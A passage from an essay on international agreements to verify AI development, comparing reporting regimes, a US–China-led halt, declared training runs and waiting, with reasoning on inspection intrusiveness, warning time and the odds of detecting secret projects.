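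Much of this argument depends on verification becoming easier, but some verification will become harder. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years. Intelligence agencies could probably find a project of the original size, but they might miss the smaller one. Highly secure chip features may take more than two years to develop, so they might arrive too late to help a country that waited for them find the most important sites.

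Scher and colleagues add that waiting could require more intrusive monitoring later. An agreement made today could focus on training. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use it, including ordinary use. Governments may also build secret data centres in the meantime.

The concern about compliant countries is more persuasive against a treaty that relies on declarations than against one with reciprocal checks, which would give the United States at least some access it lacks now. The concern about exposure is harder to dismiss. A government could postpone a treaty and still fund tests of the monitoring equipment, much as seismologists tested theirs for two decades before the test ban. If it postpones the treaty without funding tests, it may face the same objections later, with more chips to find.

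### Four questions that separate the positions

People who favour different agreements often disagree about the danger before they disagree about inspectors.

| | Wide reporting | US–China-led halt | Declared training runs | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How harmful is one undetected violation? | Usually limited | Possibly catastrophic | Serious, but a rival can respond | Less harmful than exposing secrets or losing a lead |
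| How much warning is needed? | Hours or days after an incident | Enough to stop a run before it finishes | Enough to prepare before the model is in use | Whatever spies and satellites provide |
| Whose participation is indispensable? | Countries where incidents start or spread | The United States, China and chip suppliers, then every country able to hide a dangerous project | The United States, China and countries hosting their chips | Nobody's, though export controls need allies |
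| What does inspection expose? | What members choose to report | Code, data, chip locations and researchers' work | Chip stocks, and the size and timing of runs | Nothing new |

The first question has the largest effect on how intrusive an agreement must be. Suppose governments make ten secret attempts to break a treaty, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. A missile treaty could still work, because one extra missile rarely changes the balance of power. If a single success could be catastrophic, inspectors would have to catch about 99.5 per cent of attempts to keep the chance of any success near 5 per cent. Good inspections would also deter some attempts, but probably not enough to make light reporting acceptable.

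The answer also determines who has to join. If one secret model could cause a catastrophe wherever its developers trained it, an agreement needs either many more members or strict control over chips and model weights.

Continuous monitoring can be justified when a government needs early warning, even if it could survive one violation. Annual declarations and satellites may be enough if it only needs to know within a year that its rival has moved ahead. But a government that needs a month to protect its power grid before the rival can use a new model needs sensors that report during training, and procedures that do not take weeks.

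A government's need for secrecy can then rule out the design that the other answers recommend. It might want a halt but refuse to let a rival's inspectors read its training code. It could instead accept sealed computers that report only whether it is complying, if it trusted them, or let a third party inspect for both sides. If the locations of its data centres are also too sensitive to reveal, it may accept only incident alerts.

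A government can reasonably want wide participation for some dangers and intrusive verification for others. It might want every country to report AI-enabled cyberattacks but accept inspectors only under an agreement with its main rival. Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as separate treaties created the IAEA, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced the superpowers' arsenals.
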